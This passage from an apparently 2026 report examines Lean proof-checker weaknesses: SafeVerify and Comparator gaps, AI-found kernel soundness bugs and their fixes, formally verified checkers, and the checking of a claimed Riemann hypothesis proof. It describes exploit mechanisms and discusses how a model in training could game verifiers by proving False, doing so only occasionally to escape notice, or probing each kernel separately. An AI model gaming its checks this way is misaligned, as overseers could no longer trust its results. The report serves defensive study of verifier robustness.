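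SafeVerify was supposed to reject the kind of unsafe code that Hanson used, but it looked for unsafe definitions after the replay, which leaves them out. GasStationManager moved the check ahead of the replay and released the fix within six hours. Hanson thought the trick could in principle have been used to claim the bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a website that pays for proofs and used SafeVerify to check them. Its operator, Vadim Fomin, replied that the site used play money because he hadn't been confident that it was robust.

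Hanson was not sure whether to call this a soundness bug. GasStationManager thought the kernel was partly at fault. Böving replied that the kernel has to assume well-formed data, that natural numbers were only one way to exploit this, and that someone skilled enough could almost certainly craft a compiled file with the same effect. He suspected that the Rocq kernel was vulnerable to similar attacks. He thought the only consistent defence is never to load compiled files from an untrusted author.

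Böving had worked on a tool that follows this rule, and it rejected Hanson's proof. *Comparator* comes from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, which built it for AI mathematics competitions on the website Kaggle. The organizer writes a challenge file with the theorem and a `sorry`, and the contestant sends a solution file. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as text.
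2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is identical in both, including the basic ones that the kernel treats specially.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the organizer allowed.
5. It rebuilds the solution's declarations from the text and sends them to the Lean kernel.

Exporting Hanson's proof turned the malformed value into an ordinary number, and the proof no longer worked. The table shows which checks reject each kind of false proof. The row for Hanson's proof is based on actual runs, while most of the other entries are inferred from how the tools work.

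| False proof | `#print axioms` | lean4checker | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's unfinished proofs in Lean 4.9.0 | Yes, as a missing theorem | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proof from a contradictory added axiom | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Theorem entered without a kernel check | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trail of Bits' text-slicing proof | Yes, as an extra axiom | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
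| Hanson's malformed number | No | No | Since 5 January 2026 | Yes |

Comparator also relies on several assumptions. The organizer must be able to trust the challenge file and everything it imports, and must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because the solution's code could have rewritten the challenge. The sandbox must be secure, and the organizer must not run the tool from an administrator account.

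Comparator also leaves open the gap in miniF2F's version 2c, because it can't assess a definition that the contestant supplies. If a challenge leaves a blank for whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, the contestant can fill it with the hypothesis itself. The tool's documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, for all such answers.

Comparator also assumes that the Lean kernel is correct. The organizer can relax this assumption by turning on a second checker, nanoda, so that a false proof has to pass both checkers.

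## Kernel soundness bugs found with AI

That assumption about the Lean kernel failed in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a false proof, written with AI assistance, that the kernel accepted and Comparator's other safeguards could not stop. Within a month, Lean's developers had fixed that bug and several similar ones.

### Why one false theorem is enough

Lean has a proposition called `False`, which it defines as having no proofs. From a proof of `False`, any other statement follows in one step:

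```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

Someone who has proved both A and not-A can prove any statement P. Since A is true, "A or P" is true, and since not-A rules out A, P must be true. A proof of `False` therefore lets someone prove Fermat's Last Theorem, its negation, and every problem in a benchmark, including those that would otherwise be unprovable.

This makes soundness bugs a convenient target for automated search. The searcher doesn't need to understand difficult mathematics, and there is no risk of misformalizing the statement `False`. If the kernel accepts a proof of `False` that uses no escape hatch, the searcher has found a real bug. By contrast, people who use language models to find bugs in ordinary software often have to sort through false alarms.

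A soundness bug can come from the logic, the kernel, or the software beneath the kernel. A logic is a set of rules, and those rules can be contradictory. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out to Gottlob Frege that Frege's logic allowed the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which contains itself exactly when it doesn't. In 1972 Jean-Yves Girard found a similar contradiction in an early type theory with a type of all types. Lean uses universe levels to prevent this. A contradiction in Lean's rules would affect every checker that followed them correctly, and removing it could invalidate legitimate proofs.

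An implementation bug is a difference between the rules and the program that is supposed to enforce them, usually a missing check. Another program that enforces the same rules may include that check, and adding it to the first rarely invalidates an honest proof. The kernel also relies on other software to manage memory and multiply large numbers, and a mistake there can have the same result as a missing check. All the Lean faults described here are either implementation bugs or mistakes in this supporting software.

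### A search across several kernels

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to look for soundness bugs in the kernels of several proof assistants. With some expert help, they obtained seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda (the second checker that Comparator can run), one in lean4lean (a version of the Lean kernel written in Lean), and none in the official Lean kernel.

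Stérin and colleagues cautioned against using these counts to compare the systems. The counts depend on how long the search ran on each kernel, how familiar the model was with the code, and whether two proofs with the same cause count once or twice. A larger kernel also has more code to search.

The March search found no proof of `False` in Lean, but it missed one that the official kernel would already have accepted. According to Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), a public vulnerability record, Kumar's bug was present in every Lean release before 4.32.2.

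### A fault that Comparator kept out

Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's kernel bugs, issue 14484, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, the developers released a fix on 22 July.

The fault concerned opaque declarations, which name a value that the kernel never unfolds. While working on a proof, Lean uses free variables as placeholders for temporary assumptions, such as h in "suppose h is a proof of `False`". A finished declaration must not contain any, because those assumptions no longer apply. The kernel enforced this for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, an attacker could use this to introduce a constant of type `False`.

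A malicious metaprogram can exploit the bug only if it runs in the same process as the kernel. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so its users were unaffected. According to the release notes, a metaprogram in the same process already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The code that Limperg posted in 2023 is an example.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure, starting from any positive whole number, eventually gives 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

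On 25 July Kumar published a repository with a Lean proof, containing no `sorry`, that the conjecture is false. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. Leonardo de Moura described the response in a postmortem on 1 August, which skybrian quoted at length on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

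The bug was in the way the kernel handles nested inductive types. In Lean, `inductive` defines a type by listing the ways to build its members, called constructors. Here is a harmless example:

```
inductive Box (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Box α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box Tree 7 → Tree
```

A `Box α n` holds one value of type α. The number n is a phantom parameter, meaning that it is part of the type but the constructor `mk` does not store it or depend on it. `Tree` is nested because its definition uses `Tree` inside another type, `Box`.

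The kernel has to check that a definition like `Tree` isn't circular in a harmful way. To do so, it temporarily replaces `Box Tree 7` with a special-purpose type:

1. It takes the constructors of `Box` and substitutes `Tree` for α and 7 for n.
2. This gives a temporary type with one constructor, which takes a `Tree`.
3. The 7 has now disappeared, because the constructor never mentioned n.
4. The kernel checks the temporary type.

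Before the fix, the kernel did not check the expression in the 7's position at any other point either, so an author could put something there that wasn't a number, or that made no sense, and the kernel would still add the definition to its records.

Kumar's file put a faulty projection in such a place. A projection takes a numbered field out of a structure, and the expression names the structure it expects. For example, suppose the only field of a structure C is a proof of `False`, so nobody can legitimately build a C, and the only field of another structure W is a proof of something trivial. The expression "the first field of w, where w is a C" would be a proof of `False` if w were a C. If w is actually a W, the expression is invalid, and a kernel that checks it will reject it. According to Lutra Security, the exploit applied a projection for one structure to a value of an unrelated one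 and eventually obtained a proof of `False` that depended on no axioms.

The exploit also padded two expressions until their hashes, the short numerical fingerprints the kernel uses for quick lookups, were identical, which defeated the kernel's cache of earlier results. According to the record, the padding helped the exploit reach the flaw but did not cause it.

An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the bug, because the elaborator checks the arguments of `Box` and reports an error. Kumar's file used a metaprogram to send the bad definition directly to the kernel. The kernel is meant to catch mistakes made by more complicated code such as the elaborator, but in this case the elaborator was stricter.

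Most defences for untrusted proofs did not work against this exploit. The file had no `sorry` or added axiom, and it did not turn off the kernel check, so listing its axioms would not have exposed it. Replaying it through the same kernel would have given the same wrong answer. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 confirm that the bug was exploitable even with Comparator. Unlike Hanson's malformed number, Kumar's bad definition survived the export to text.

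### How one file passed two checkers

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did not have the bug in nested types, but a week-old version accepted Kumar's file because of a different bug.

Unlike the official kernel, nanoda checked the expression in the phantom position. However, it didn't check that the structure named in a projection matched the type of the value. Jeremy Chen had reported this mistake, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. The faulty projection exploited both gaps:

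| Checker | Checks the phantom argument | Catches a projection with the wrong structure | Accepts the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before 4.32.2 | No | Never gets that far | Yes |
| Nanoda before its fix | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nanoda after its fix | Yes | Yes | No |

De Moura's postmortem and Lean's release notes attribute the projection mistake to nanoda alone. Lutra Security's record also attributes it to the official kernel, but the postmortem and release notes are the better authority on Lean's own code.

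According to the postmortem excerpts that skybrian posted, the proof was deliberately built to pass both checkers, using an expression that the kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted. It is unclear why the two bugs came to light within about a week of each other. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, it would have needed to discover only the kernel bug itself.

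Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find this bug, which would explain the timing. This is compatible with Kumar's account. If many people gain access to such models at once, their discoveries will cluster even if none of them copies another. Hulin's discovery in the same month fits Breitner's explanation, as do the faults that OpenAI's models found in August. However, publicity could also explain the August discoveries, because a famous bug draws more people to search the kernel.

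Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, discussed the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He said he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and another could appear the next day.

### What the review found

Lean's developers then looked for similar faults. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list 12 kernel changes. Two fix the Hulin and Kumar bugs, three fix other definite soundness bugs, and one fixes a possible soundness issue. The other six deal with faults that aren't known to be exploitable or add extra checks.

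One of the three new bugs was in Lean's module system. Another arose because the kernel uses names containing `_nested` for its temporary types, and a user could declare a type whose name clashed with one of these. Neither affected people who used Comparator. In the third, the kernel did not recognize some roundabout ways of writing a universe level that can turn out to mean `Prop`, the universe of propositions. This bug did affect Comparator users, unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

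To see why that matters, consider how Lean treats proofs. It regards any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a proof must not reveal any data. Suppose a proposition P had two proofs, p carrying the value `true` and q carrying the value `false`, and Lean allowed someone to read the value back out. Then

true = value(p) = value(q) = false,

where the middle step holds because p = q. This is a contradiction, and `False` follows from it. Lean therefore restricts what anyone can extract from a proof, and the restriction works only if the kernel can tell which types are propositions.

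Two faults that OpenAI's internal models found later in August broke the same restriction in different ways. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported both, and the developers fixed them in version 4.33.1 on 21 August. In the simpler case, a kernel function decided whether something was a proposition by calculating its type. If the calculation got stuck, the function returned "no" instead of reporting an error, and the kernel then treated reading out data as safe. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for that version, nanoda also accepted the false proof, this time without help from a separate bug. The developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it.

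The other fault came from how the kernel cached results. The kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones, so it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail on A and C. To save time, the kernel put expressions it had found equal into a common group and accepted any two members of a group as equal. Its answer about A and C therefore depended on which comparisons it had already made.

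An extra "yes" is harmless if the two expressions are equal, but getting both "yes" and "no" to the same question while building a single definition is dangerous. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents an exploit that does this. For every inductive type, the kernel generates an induction principle, with a stated type and a rule for computing with it. The exploit made hashes match while the kernel wrote the type but not while it wrote the rule. As a result, the type called for four inputs, including an induction hypothesis, but the rule supplied only three. The next input took the place of the missing one, which turned a proposition into `Bool`, the type whose two members are `true` and `false`.

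The exploit also worked on Lean 4.28.0, five feature releases before the bug was fixed. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits for this bug, and nanoda caught both.

Selsam's third report described a bug in Lean's runtime, the software beneath the kernel. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory so that it can free an object when nothing uses it. If the count grows too large, it wraps around, and the runtime may free an object that is still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove `False`. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected.

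The same release also addressed bugs in GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers. In versions before 6.3.0, these bugs can make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0 or newer, and the kernel rejects any number that would take up more than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit.

Excluding GMP, the table lists the eight definite routes to a false theorem that Lean's developers closed between 22 July and 21 August. Its Comparator entries for the first two August faults in the equality and proposition tests are inferred from the fact that other checkers could read the exported exploits.

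| Fault | Found by | Fixed in | Works through Comparator without nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations | Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.32.1 | No |
| Phantom arguments in nested types | Kumar with AI assistance | 4.32.2 | Yes |
| Module system | Not stated | 4.33.0 | No |
| Clash with `_nested` names | Not stated | 4.33.0 | No |
| Unrecognized `Prop` levels | Not stated | 4.33.0 | Yes |
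| Order-dependent equality test | OpenAI's models | 4.33.1 | Yes |
| Stuck test for propositions | OpenAI's models | 4.33.1 | Yes |
| Reference count overflow | OpenAI's models | 4.33.1 | Not stated |

Eight soundness bugs in 30 days is a poor record for a kernel valued mainly for being small enough to trust. The bugs were not all found the same way, though, and triggering them required deliberate construction. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.34.0 explain that the three bugs Selsam reported matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for people compiling their own work. A mathematician writing ordinary Lean is very unlikely to make billions of references to one object or to choose constants whose hashes collide.

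Lean's *Checker "official"* shows that the kernel of version 4.35.0, which came after all these fixes, still accepts Mathlib, in about 34 minutes. The new kernel should have rejected any Mathlib theorem that depended on one of the repaired faults.

### Whether a model has done this in training

There is no published case of a model exploiting a kernel soundness bug during training without being asked to look for one. DeepSeek's false proofs are the closest, but Lean dropped those theorems before they reached the kernel. In December 2025, Jason Rute warned on the Lean community's chat that AI systems might exploit Lean's quirks, including a true soundness bug, but added that such exploits had been rare so far.

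The discoveries of 2026 don't change that answer. Hulin used a model as an assistant, and Kumar's proof was also AI-assisted. Lean's notes attribute the discovery of the August faults to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests that OpenAI was deliberately looking for them. But the notes don't include the models' instructions or indicate whether any exploit first appeared in a training run.

If a model's training harness lets it run metaprograms next to the kernel, the model will probably find easier ways to cheat before it finds a kernel bug. Kernel bugs become a more likely target once developers have closed the easier routes, which Comparator is meant to do.

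A model that had learned to prove `False` could solve every problem. If it did so routinely, developers would probably notice, because its pass rate would jump and it would "prove" statements known to be false. LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers noticed a cruder exploit through a similar jump. A model that used the trick only occasionally, on hard lemmas, would be much harder to catch. Kumar's file attracted immediate attention because the Collatz conjecture is well known to be open, but few people would look closely at a proof of one obscure lemma among a million others. OffSeq, a vulnerability tracker, had no record of anyone exploiting Hulin's bug as of 21 November 2026, but it tracks attacks on computers and would not show exploitation in a private training run.

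Future models also won't have to discover these bugs themselves, because the exploits are public and will probably appear in their training data. Researchers often keep using an old version of Lean to keep their results comparable. Vamshi and Yang, for example, ran their tests in August 2026 on Lean 4.15.0. If Lutra Security's record is right, that version contains the phantom-parameter bug, and an audit with `#print axioms` would not reveal a proof that used it.

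## Independent and formally verified proof checkers

At least four of the kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the summer of 2026 let a false proof through Comparator when it ran the official kernel alone. Running nanoda as well would have blocked the false proof in two of these cases. In the other two, nanoda also accepted it, because of the same mistake or, in a week-old copy, a different one. Four cases are a small sample, but people expect two programs written by different authors in different languages to fail together far less often.

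### When the odds multiply

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains why Lean's developers recommend several kernels. Trusting one program is risky, so they advise users to export their proofs and run separately written checkers on them, in the hope that the checkers don't share a bug. This worked well for years, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs and began writing much longer proofs.

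If each of two kernels accepts one bad proof in 1,000 and their faults are unrelated, about one bad proof in a million passes both. A third such kernel reduces this to one in a billion. But suppose a tenth of each kernel's wrong acceptances come from a mistake that all the kernels share, perhaps because their developers copied the design of the official kernel. Then about one bad proof in 10,000 passes both, a hundred times as many as if their faults were unrelated. Adding more kernels with the same mistake hardly changes this figure.

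Multiplying the odds also assumes that bad proofs turn up at random. Someone who wants a bad proof that both kernels accept can search in stages. It takes about 1,000 tries to find one that the first kernel accepts. If the searcher can vary that proof so that the first kernel still accepts it, about 1,000 more tries should produce a version that the second kernel accepts too.

| Kernels to fool | Tries needed at random | Tries needed in stages |
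|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 3,000 |

The false Collatz proof suits this method because its author could change the part that got it past the old version of nanoda while keeping the part that got it past the official kernel.

A model can search in stages only if it sees each kernel's result separately. A training harness can hide the separate results by rewarding only proofs that every kernel accepts. But the kernels are public, so a model that can run programs during training could test its proofs against each one.

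### The Lean Kernel Arena

The best evidence on how often real checkers make the same mistakes comes from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs checkers for Lean proofs on a common set of tests. On 28 November 2026 it listed 36 checkers in 14 programming languages, including COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. The tests are 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no expected answer.

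A checker can accept a test, reject it or decline to give a verdict, for example because it doesn't support some feature of Lean. The Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined, and treats only wrong verdicts as errors. Accepting an invalid proof is the worst error, since a user would take a false theorem for a true one. Declining is safe as long as the harness around the checker treats a missing verdict as a failure.

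The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. lean4lean accepts no invalid tests but rejects 7 valid ones, so a program that declined every test would rank above it. One of those 7 is a 1.5 GB test named `navier-stokes-euler`, which the official kernel and most other checkers accept.

The official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and two newer checkers called con-leche and con-ron accept none of the invalid tests. Nine checkers accept at least one:

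| Checker | Language | Invalid tests accepted | Accepts `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested` |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenet-jvm | Java | 1 | No |
| nanoclo | Rust | 2 | Yes |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | Yes |
| canonical-min | Lean | 2 | No |
| lazylean | C++ | 3 | Yes |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | No |
| metalean-slow | Lean | 4 | Yes |
| metalean-fast | Lean | 5 | Yes |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | Yes |

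Six of the nine accept the same invalid test, shown in the last column. Its name suggests that it involves nested types and Lean's rule that any two proofs of a proposition are equal, which were also behind several of the summer's kernel bugs. The checkers also share mistakes more often than chance would predict. Judging by their names, the two metalean checkers are versions of one program, and so are the two nanoclo checkers. Excluding those two pairs, there are 23 cases in which two checkers accept the same invalid test. There would have been only three or four if each checker's mistakes had been spread randomly across the tests.

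This clustering comes from the weaker checkers, so it doesn't give a rate for the official kernel and nanoda. It does show that authors working in different languages make mistakes in the same places, because some of Lean's rules are hard to implement.

A perfect score on the 97 invalid tests is weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs. Some of the tests, such as `rec-missing-ih`, cover known bugs that the official kernel's developers had already fixed. Most of the tests are public, so a checker's developers can also keep adjusting it until it passes.

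### What lean4lean set out to prove

A mathematical proof about a checker can in principle rule out bugs that nobody has thought to test for. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) introduced the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it. It could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

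The lean4lean project aimed to prove the main properties of Lean's logic as formal theorems, since the argument for its soundness had existed only on paper. It also aimed to show that the program follows the logic's rules. Carneiro proved this for parts of the kernel, and the work exposed a soundness bug, which he fixed. The unproved parts have no more assurance than ordinary code. In March 2026 the search by Tristan Stérin and colleagues still found a proof of `False` that lean4lean accepted.

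### What the theorem about con-leche says

In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced in October that Lean 4.35.0 came with con-leche, which he describes as the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner.

The theorem states that every environment (record of declarations) that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each term of the type. `False` has no proofs, so the model assigns it the empty set. If con-leche accepted an environment containing a proof of `False`, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set, which has no members. The theorem therefore rules out any fault that would let con-leche accept a proof of `False`, including missing checks of the kind that let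 the false Collatz proof through.

The theorem assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If someone used Lean's three standard axioms to prove that a full checker for Lean never accepts a proof of `False`, they would have proved in Lean that Lean is consistent. Such a proof could exist only if Lean were inconsistent, and it would be worthless as evidence because an inconsistent system can prove anything.

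The assumption here is mild by mathematicians' standards. They already knew that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when an unlimited supply of inaccessible cardinals is added. These are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. Many mathematicians have worked with them for decades, and nobody has found a contradiction.

Relying on con-leche's proof is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked it, and that kernel had just gone through a summer of soundness bugs. A model that writes a proof about a checker could, in principle, exploit a bug in the kernel that checks the proof. The Arena offers some reassurance. Of its 36 checkers, 27 accept a large test called `con-leche`, which is apparently an export of the project itself. These include nanoda and lean4lean, and an exploit of this kind would have to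 work against all 27.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. In the Arena it declines 6 of the 150 valid tests and 3 of the invalid ones. One of the valid tests it declines is `cedar`, a large one that the official kernel checks in under three minutes. Although con-leche is formally verified, it uses about half as much computing time as the official kernel to check Mathlib.

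### The parts outside the theorem

A theorem about con-leche's source code doesn't cover the machine code that runs. Lean's compiler could translate the program wrongly, or Lean's runtime could corrupt its memory. The reference-count bug that OpenAI's models found in August 2026 was a runtime fault of this kind, and it could have affected a verified program too.

Breitner's answer was con-ron. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the Rust version refines con-leche's algorithm. Roughly, this means that con-ron accepts a proof only if con-leche's algorithm would accept it. The guarantee is then a chain:

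1. If con-ron accepts an environment, con-leche's algorithm accepts it as well.
2. If con-leche's algorithm accepts it, the environment has a model, assuming that the set theory is consistent.
3. If the environment has a model, it contains no proof of `False`.

De Moura argues for running both because the two programs share an algorithm but not a compiler or a runtime. A bug in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to appear in Rust's as well. The multiplication argument works better here than for two unverified kernels. If the proofs are right, the algorithm can't cause a shared mistake, and the remaining faults lie in software that was developed separately. But nobody has measured how likely such faults are, and the argument now depends on Aeneas representing the Rust program correctly.

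A theorem about environments also doesn't by itself cover the parser, which builds the environment from the exported text. If the parser misread a definition, the checker could receive a harmless environment that differed from the one in the file. Separately written checkers such as nanoda provide some protection because they have their own parsers. A faulty processor or memory chip could corrupt any of these programs, and repeating the check on other machines guards against this.

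Lean 4.35.0 makes these precautions easier. Its `lake check` command exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron, and a copy of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of continuing with a wrong answer.

No amount of search will find a bug that con-leche's theorem excludes, so the claim that more search does not weaken the check is proven in this case, but only for the checking algorithm. A determined searcher would instead target the compiler, the runtime, the parser or the theorem statement.

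### A proof that nobody could read

The largest test of these methods came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes how prime numbers are distributed.

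Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, about 21 times as many files as Mathlib. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he said the printed proof would be far too long for any human to check. Experts normally provide a second opinion on a proof of a famous problem, but here checking depended almost entirely on the verifier. Almost every earlier claim to have proved the hypothesis had been wrong.

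### Matching the statement

Mathlib already contained the hypothesis. Lightly rewritten, its definition is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here s is a complex number and `s.re` is its real part. The first condition requires s to be a zero of the zeta function. The second excludes the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean must assign it one, as it does for 1/0. The conditions are not vacuous, since mathematicians have located many zeros that satisfy them, the first near 1/2 + 14.13i.

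Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the project that gave Mathlib its theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis. Their paper appeared 20 months before Alpöge's announcement, so his search did not influence the wording. Mathlib's maintainers have also checked the statement, according to *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who claim to have proved a famous theorem.

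The guide also describes how a file can use Lean's flexible syntax to redefine the natural numbers or basic operations and then prove something that only looks like a famous theorem. A reader could easily miss this, so the theorem in Alpöge's library needed to match Mathlib's statement in every underlying definition, not just in its wording.

To test this, volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a day after the announcement. It reports that two separate tools, Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, compared that file with Alpöge's theorem, and both found that the theorem's statement is exactly Mathlib's.

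### Rebuilding and rechecking the proof

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept the most detailed public record of the checks. The table is based on the log he had published by the evening of 20 November (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), with a note on what each check guards against.

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
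| Rebuild every file with Lean 4.33.1 | Missing or broken parts | No errors in 175,187 files |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | `sorry`, added axioms, `native_decide` | The three standard axioms only |
| Compare the compiled Mathlib files with the official copies | An altered definition of the zeta function | 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 others identical, byte for byte |
| Match the five theorems to the separate statement file | A theorem that only looks right | All five match |
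| Replay every compiled file through the official kernel | Theorems that entered Lean's records unchecked | No rejections |
| Run other kernels on the exported proof | A bug in the official kernel | nanoda and con-leche accept |

The axiom check mattered because Lean 4.33.1 still had the text-slicing fault that Trail of Bits exploited, and a proof that used the fault would have shown an extra axiom.

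To guard against tampering with the challenge file, Sutherland also checked that his export of it had the same cryptographic hash as one that another group's automated system had published.

According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the library by 21 November and obtained the same exported file, which rules out a hardware glitch or a corrupted download. Malicious source code would still give everyone who compiled it the same bad export. Running the kernels on the export, which is plain text and can't execute anything, protects against that.

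### Which checkers have correctness proofs

According to de Moura, con-leche's formal proof covers its algorithm and assumes a consistent set theory, and con-ron's proof ties it to that algorithm. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports more loosely that both checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Nanoda and the official kernel are ordinary programs without such a proof.

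| Checker | Language | What its formal proof covers | Result on the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | None | Accepted |
| nanoda | Rust | None | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| lean4lean | Lean | Parts of the program | Accepted every file, five of them on a second run |
| con-leche | Lean | The checking algorithm | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Rust | Agreement with con-leche's algorithm | Accepted |

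The times and the detail about lean4lean come from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report on Sutherland's log. lean4lean initially reached its computing-step limit on five files, then accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Under the Arena's definitions, the initial results were declined tests, not rejections.

The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof by 21 November. Sutherland's own run of that check and his run of Comparator were both still in progress on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report. His replay of the compiled files had already finished. The accounts are compatible because the communities could draw on other people's runs.

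If the kernels correctly enforce Lean's logic and that logic is consistent, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis is true, whether or not inaccessible cardinals exist. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · ln(ln n), where γ ≈ 0.577. If the hypothesis were false, some n would violate this bound, and a finite calculation in Lean would prove it. Lean could then both prove and disprove the hypothesis, so its logic would be inconsistent.

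### What could still be wrong

The checks may still be less independent than they look. Claude helped find the proof, and it also wrote con-leche and con-leche's correctness proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If Claude had a systematic blind spot or a habit of exploiting verifiers, it could have affected several of these steps.

The official kernel and nanoda are older programs that Claude didn't design for this purpose, and many people compiled the library themselves. A false proof would have needed a trick that worked on both kernels and on con-leche. The model could in principle have studied con-leche's code, since con-leche shipped in mid-October and Alpöge, according to HeadTopics, began serious work on the problem on 6 October. But the theorem about con-leche leaves only its surroundings, such as the compiler or the parser, to exploit.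 Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

The communities' certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's other results extend it to all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. The proof does not cover the wider families of L-functions sometimes included under the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis", as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out.

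Whenever someone finds a kernel bug, anyone can easily recheck a proof in this form by running the corrected kernel on the same exported file, as Lean's developers do with Mathlib. There is time for this before the million-dollar prize for the problem becomes an issue. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved, and unwire.hk reports that the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two more years, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

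## Test suites as correctness checks for AI-optimized code

Anyone who doubts a Lean proof can run a second proof kernel on the exported file, but developers who want faster code rarely have a proof to recheck. Most compare outputs instead, so a search for faster code can settle on any program that matches the old one on the tested inputs, even if it behaves differently on others.

### What a passed test establishes

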